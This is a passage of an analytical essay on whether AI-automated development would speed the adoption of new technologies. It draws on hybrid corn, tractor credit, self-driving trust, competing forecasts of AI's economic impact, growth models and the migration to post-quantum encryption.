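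Faster development might have shortened the 7 years as well. Hybrids were a doubtful purchase on an average Iowa farm until about 1937. The number of comparisons a farmer needs to judge a seed falls with the square of the seed's advantage, so a seed with twice the advantage would need a quarter as many. With good seed on sale everywhere in 1918, American farmers might have reached 70% adoption within about ten years, including two or three years for the first few buyers.

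Corn's growing time limits how much automation could have sped this up, because breeders and farmers both had to wait for each crop. Better theory might have cut the number of generations, but not the time each one took to grow. Ten years is therefore optimistic, but it is a much better estimate for automated development than 21 years, which is based on the assumption that invention ended when the seed first went on sale.

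### Information, profit and credit

Automated development would probably loosen the limit set by profitability most directly, by making products better or cheaper. Some evidence suggests that faster improvement speeds up adoption. In *Relationship between Technological Improvement and Innovation Diffusion*, JongRoul Woo and Christopher Magee studied 18 products and found that those based on faster-improving technologies spread significantly faster. The technologies kept improving at the same rate late in the S-curve, when adoption was slowing, so the slowdown came from a shortage of remaining buyers.

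This result counts against the idea that adoption takes a fixed time, but it doesn't show that doubling the rate of improvement would halve the time. Eighteen products is a small sample, and all of them had spread widely enough to have an adoption curve. Faster adoption may also have caused some of the improvement, since sales can fund research, as Pioneer's seed income did. The technologies that improve fastest tend to be electronic, and electronic products are often cheap to ship and easy to use, which would make them spread quickly anyway.

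Faster improvement also gives buyers a reason to wait, as it did with tractors. If better models arrived every month, a sensible buyer might keep putting off the purchase. Software sold by subscription mostly avoids this problem. The limit would therefore loosen most for software and least for expensive machines that cannot be upgraded.

Automation could make information about new products easier or harder to get. An AI assistant can compare fifty products in minutes, work out what each would save on a particular farm, and explain the result in plain language. This would help most where buyers now rely on a neighbour's experience because they cannot judge the evidence themselves. But automated development would also produce many more products, and automated marketing would produce more claims about them. A hospital buyer who can seriously consider 20 products a year would see half of them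 if makers launched 40, but only one in twenty if they launched 400, so a good product would be much less likely to get a trial. The buyer could use an AI system to narrow the list, but would then have to trust its judgment and trust that no seller had influenced it.

Credit becomes less of a problem when a product gets cheaper, and it hardly matters for a chatbot that costs nothing to try. But faster development could make loans for machines harder to get, because lenders want to be repaid while the machine is still worth something as security. The $1,000 tractor in the earlier example cost $136 a year on a ten-year loan at 6%. If the lender expects a better model to make the tractor almost worthless in three years and wants the loan repaid by then, the yearly cost rises to $374. The tractor saves a 160-acre farm $240 a year, which covers the $136 payment but not the $374 one, even though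 the tractor is as useful and the farmer as creditworthy as before.

Interest rates might also rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Both effects would hurt small firms and poor countries most, since they already pay more to borrow. Renting could help them avoid both effects, because the owner of many machines can spread the risk. AI companies already rent out their models.

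### Reorganisation by AI, and firms that start with it

Automated development could make the need for complementary changes less of a limit on adoption if AI did the reorganising. Much of the work of installing software is reading a firm's documents, connecting databases, rewriting old programs and testing the result. A complex code migration at Google took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

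If AI agents can do this for outside customers, the shortage of engineers for AI developers to send to customers would matter much less. A developer could set up its product in a million small firms at once. Google's migration is a favourable example, though, because its engineers own the code, can read all of it, and can test whether the migration worked. At a family building firm, half the information an AI system would need may be in two people's heads. An agent could interview them, as knowledge engineers once interviewed specialists, but it could not settle a dispute between them about who approves an invoice.

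AI developers face the fewest such obstacles. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. If the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds rose by 2.2 in eighteen months, which gives a speed, b, of about 1.5 a year. At that speed, the climb from 10% to 90% would take three years, compared with a little over four for hybrid corn in Iowa. Human engineers review all of this code, so the share is a better measure of how much typing they have handed over than of how much judgement.

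OpenAI's spending figures give a better idea of depth of use. In October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000 a year, probably more than many of the researchers' salaries. The company pays less than list price for its own models, but this is still much heavier use than the surveyed executives' average of 1.5 hours a week.

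Ordinary diffusion limits AI self-improvement less than any other part of automated development, because AI developers can adopt their own systems without relying on outside customers, regulators or sales staff. They could therefore keep improving AI quickly even if every other industry adopted it slowly, as long as they could pay for the work.

New firms may be the quickest way for other industries to change. A firm that starts with AI has no old routines to give up, like the new cotton mills in North Carolina that began with electricity. How fast the whole industry changes depends on how fast new firms take customers from old ones. If new firms take 5% of the older firms' remaining business each year, the older firms will lose half their original business in about thirteen and a half years. At 20% a year, that falls to just over three years.

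AI might help new firms displace old ones faster by making it cheaper to start a firm and by giving newcomers a larger cost advantage. A two-person company could offer bookkeeping to thousands of customers, but it would have much more trouble replacing a hospital, a bank or an electricity supplier, where entry requires licences, capital and years of reputation. Old firms can also buy the newcomers, or copy them once they see customers leaving. Displacement would therefore loosen the limit on adoption mainly in industries where customers can switch easily.

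### Trust

Trust is the limit that automated development seems least able to remove, partly because it comes from experience with the finished product. For example, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, says that deploying such cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. By then, Waymo had worked on driverless cars for more than 15 years, and its cars had covered 200 million miles without a driver. Waymo has an interest in making this claim, since it makes the company's experience look hard for new rivals to match.

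Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about 46 days. A larger fleet shortens the test, but a city has to trust the cars before it will allow 10,000 of them on its streets.

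Faster development can make this worse. If engineers change the driving software every week, most of the evidence collected is about earlier versions, and regulators have to decide how far it applies to the new one. They could accept simulations or treat small changes as harmless, but they would have to trust whichever method replaced road testing. Fast development can also put people off, as it did with some who refused COVID-19 vaccines.

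AI could still loosen the limit by producing better evidence. It could find faults before a product goes on sale, identify the rare situations that matter most, and monitor every user afterwards. If the product is software, AI can sometimes prove that certain faults cannot occur. But a proof cannot cover everything that might happen on a road or in a patient's body, and most people would accept it only because experts they trusted did.

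Whether customers adopt a product also depends on who is liable when it makes a mistake. New insurance or new laws could settle that within a year or two. Neither the insurance nor the laws depend on how fast the technology improves, although a long record of few claims would make the insurance cheaper.

### Funding and physical construction

If AI does most of the research, a new product costs less to develop and needs fewer sales to repay the investment. In the earlier example, a software firm that spent $100 million a year needed $392 million from investors if its sales grew by 50% a year. With the same sales and spending of $20 million a year, it would need only $15 million, all in the first two years, when it sold $10 million and $15 million. Many products that investors would have given up on could then survive a slow start.

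AI development itself has gone the other way. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improving AI "a key component of the AI investment thesis". He also conceded that revenue does not justify the spending, and warned of a possible "air pocket". Automated development may thus depend on patient investors more than do the technologies it is meant to speed up.

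For much of 2026, AI developers' revenue gave investors a reason to be patient. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue growth paused that autumn, which shows how quickly such a rate can become out of date. If the pause lasts, investors might stop funding the developers before AI can do the work that holds research back without human help.

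Replacing physical equipment is slow because the existing stock is large compared with yearly purchases. Americans own roughly 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. If an AI system designed a perfect car tomorrow and every buyer chose it immediately, replacing the fleet would still take about 18 years at that rate. Better design would shorten that time only if it also led people to buy more cars each year.

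Automated development might make old equipment worth abandoning before it wears out, because an owner should scrap a working machine once a new one costs less in total than the old one costs to run. In the earlier example, the steam-powered factory spent $9 on each product, while a new electric factory would cost $10 per product, including construction. Cutting the electric factory's cost by 20% would bring it to $8, and the owner should then replace the old factory at once. The pace of replacement would then depend on how quickly builders can put up new factories.

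Builders could become the scarcest resource. Thousands of new designs would compete for the same electricians, transformers and power grid connections, so each project might take longer. Robots could eventually supply some of the labour, but existing factories would have to build the first ones, and minerals, sites and permits would still be in short supply. Building can speed up when governments want it badly enough. American car makers switched to making aircraft and tanks within about a year of the country entering the Second World War, though they had a guaranteed buyer and an emergency to justify the cost.

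### The case that the outside limits will hold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known argument for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications each have their own speed limits. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

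Their argument does not depend on AI research staying slow. Faster research improves the methods, but a new method changes nothing in a hospital until someone builds it into an application and the hospital learns to use it. They also argue that applications improve through use. Developers find out how a system fails by using it in easy cases first and widening its scope as evidence comes in, as Waymo did, and a laboratory cannot learn all of this on its own, even with very capable models.

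One way to attack this position is to accept the stages but claim that AI passes through them unusually fast. Scott Alexander, a blogger who works with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made this argument in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He pointed out that many professionals, including doctors, were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions to approve. Individuals can therefore adopt AI even in fields that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be cautious.

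That argument works well for adoption but less well for depth of use. A doctor who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot has changed one step of the process, while the hospital's staffing, records and liability stay the same. In the United States, far more workers use generative AI than rely on it for much of their work, which is consistent with both points.

The other objection is that sufficiently capable AI would get round slow institutions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes governments creating special zones where AI systems run factories free of the usual rules, because each fears falling behind its rivals. In this scenario, automated AI research comes first and needs no outside customers. By the time ordinary firms face decisions about adoption, the systems are far better than people at overcoming obstacles. The METR estimate supports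 the early part of the scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the estimate puts the acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s timetable. The later part depends on government decisions, for which there is no comparable evidence.

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint article in *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", a system that can do nearly everything people can do, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and went into use soon. They disagreed about how likely it was to arrive and go into use that soon.

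### The case that the real limit is capability

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, doubts that adoption is the main thing holding AI back. In his December 2025 essay *Thoughts on AI progress*, he called the appeal to slow diffusion "cope" for what the models could not yet do. Patel argued that if AI models were really like people on a server, firms would take them on faster than they hire people. A model can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share whatever one of them learns. Employers also risk choosing badly when they hire a person, whereas every copy of a good model is equally good. Firms pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages, and AI companies earned a tiny fraction of that.

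Patel is right that earlier technologies are a poor guide on this point, because an electric motor could not rearrange the factory around itself, while a system as able as a good employee could do much of its own installation. Patel's argument explains less well why use differed so much between countries and workplaces with access to the same models.

Firms have also built up safeguards around hiring over a long time. A manager knows roughly what a qualified accountant will and will not do, whom to blame for a mistake and how to dismiss someone. Firms have less experience to rely on with AI, and all copies of a system share the same faults. These problems would slow the adoption of even a very capable system for a while, but Patel could reasonably reply that the prospect of saving trillions of dollars would get firms to solve them quickly.

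### Two models of growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, estimates the combined effect of these limits on the whole economy. Their model divides production into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. The tasks that people still do are "weak links" that hold back output however fast the machines improve. Using estimates from American history, they find that automation speeds up economic growth over the next 75 years, but very gradually. Output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

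The research example above shows how this works. If coding becomes free but is only half the job, research output can rise no more than fourfold when σ is 0.5. More generally, if machines do a share a of all tasks at no cost, and all the workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)²

The formula gives 4 when a, the share of tasks automated, is one half, 100 when it is nine-tenths, and 10,000 when it is 99%. Weak links keep growth modest while people still do a large part of the work, but they matter much less once people do only a little. The slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model therefore depends heavily on how quickly machines take over further tasks, and the past is a doubtful guide to that if AI systems begin to do the automating. The formula also overstates the gains, because it treats machines as free and assumes that displaced workers can immediately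 move into the remaining jobs, for example from accounting to nursing.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered what would happen if AI could replace human labour broadly. Growth today is limited partly because nobody can manufacture more workers. Suppose a computer that does one worker's job costs $50,000 and earns its owner $50,000 a year after running costs. If owners spend half of that on more of these computers, the number of computers grows by 50% a year. More workers also produce more inventions, which make every worker more productive, so growth could speed up further. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that growth about ten times as fast as today's was plausible.

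They considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was not justified either. The example shows why, because it assumes that the millionth artificial worker earns as much as the first. Earnings would fall if the extra workers had too few machines, sites or customers, and how far they fell would depend on the physical limits that construction crews and permits impose. The argument also mostly concerns what would happen after AI could do most jobs, rather than how long firms would take to hand them over.

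The disagreements are partly about the future of AI and partly about how firms behave, so different observations would count against each view.

| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor: big effects take decades | Within a few years of AI becoming able to do the work, hospitals, banks and other cautious organisations reorganise around it and their productivity jumps |
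| Alexander: AI spreads abnormally fast | Professionals keep using AI widely for years, but the share of their work that it does hardly grows as the models improve |
| Patel: missing capability is the limit | AI systems match good remote employees in realistic trials lasting months, and most firms still decline to use them a few years later |
| Jones and Tonetti: weak links make acceleration slow | Growth in output per person rises by several percentage points for years while people still do many essential tasks |
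| Erdil and Besiroglu: broad automation could bring explosive growth | AI and robots can replace most workers cheaply for a decade, and growth stays near its old rate |

Only Alexander's view and Patel's are easy to test soon. The others depend on what happens once AI reaches a level it has not yet reached in most jobs, or on growth figures that take years to settle. The share of working hours that AI assists would be the most useful number to watch. Its slow rise since 2024 counts against Alexander's view if the models were already good enough, and is about what Patel would expect if they were not.

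### Replacing the world's encryption

The switch to new encryption shows what happens when AI speeds up discovery and users have to respond. Most secure websites, payments and messages have relied on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to calculate, could solve them. Cryptographers have designed replacements, and the US standards agency, NIST, published the first three standards for them in August 2024. The main ones rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

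Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours to find the attack, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and they could act that fast because nobody was using it yet.

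On 30 November Anthropic published further results, including a faster quantum attack on some lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack did not break the American standards but was likely to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to the new encryption. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that American officials urged a faster switch that same week because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

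Such discoveries make the switch more urgent, but they could also slow it. An organisation that reads about attacks on old and new encryption in the same week may wait for experts to settle on something better. The panel's advice to carry on may therefore have mattered as much as its mathematics.

The new encryption has spread very fast where software updates itself. Google turned it on for users of its Chrome browser in 2024, and Apple followed in 2025. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, found that the new encryption protected about 13% of the traffic it measured at the end of 2024 and about 52% of human traffic a year later. That implies a logistic speed of about 2 a year, twice that of hybrid corn in Iowa. At that speed, adoption would climb from 10% to 90% in a little over two years. Browser makers and Cloudflare made the decision for nearly all of the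 users.

Adoption was much lower where each organisation had to act. F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, found in mid-2025 that 8.6% of the million most popular websites supported the new encryption. The share was 42% among the top 100 sites but only about 3% among banks. These figures are only roughly comparable with Cloudflare's, which counts traffic rather than websites, because a few large sites carry much of the traffic. But banks had the same access to the free standards as anyone else, and more reason than most to want them.

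To switch to new encryption, a bank has to find every program, card terminal and cash machine that uses the old kind, ask suppliers whether they support the new one, replace digital certificates and check that nothing stops working. Some equipment cannot be updated, so engineers have to replace it. The replacement of SHA-1, a method of verifying data, gives an idea of how long this can take. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced a serious weakness in SHA-1 in 2005, when a stronger method already existed. Chrome accepted website certificates that used SHA-1 until January 2017, twelve years later.

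AI could shorten this migration considerably. Agents can search millions of lines of code for the old cryptographic methods, write the replacements and test them, much as they did in Google's code migration. They cannot visit a cash machine to update it or approve the change on the bank's behalf. NIST's 2024 draft timetable would discourage the most common older methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. That allows a decade or so for work that browsers finished in a few updates.

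The delay matters even before anybody builds a quantum computer that can break the old encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If a bank sends customer records with the old encryption in 2029 and they must stay secret for ten years, any such machine that appears before 2039 puts them at risk.
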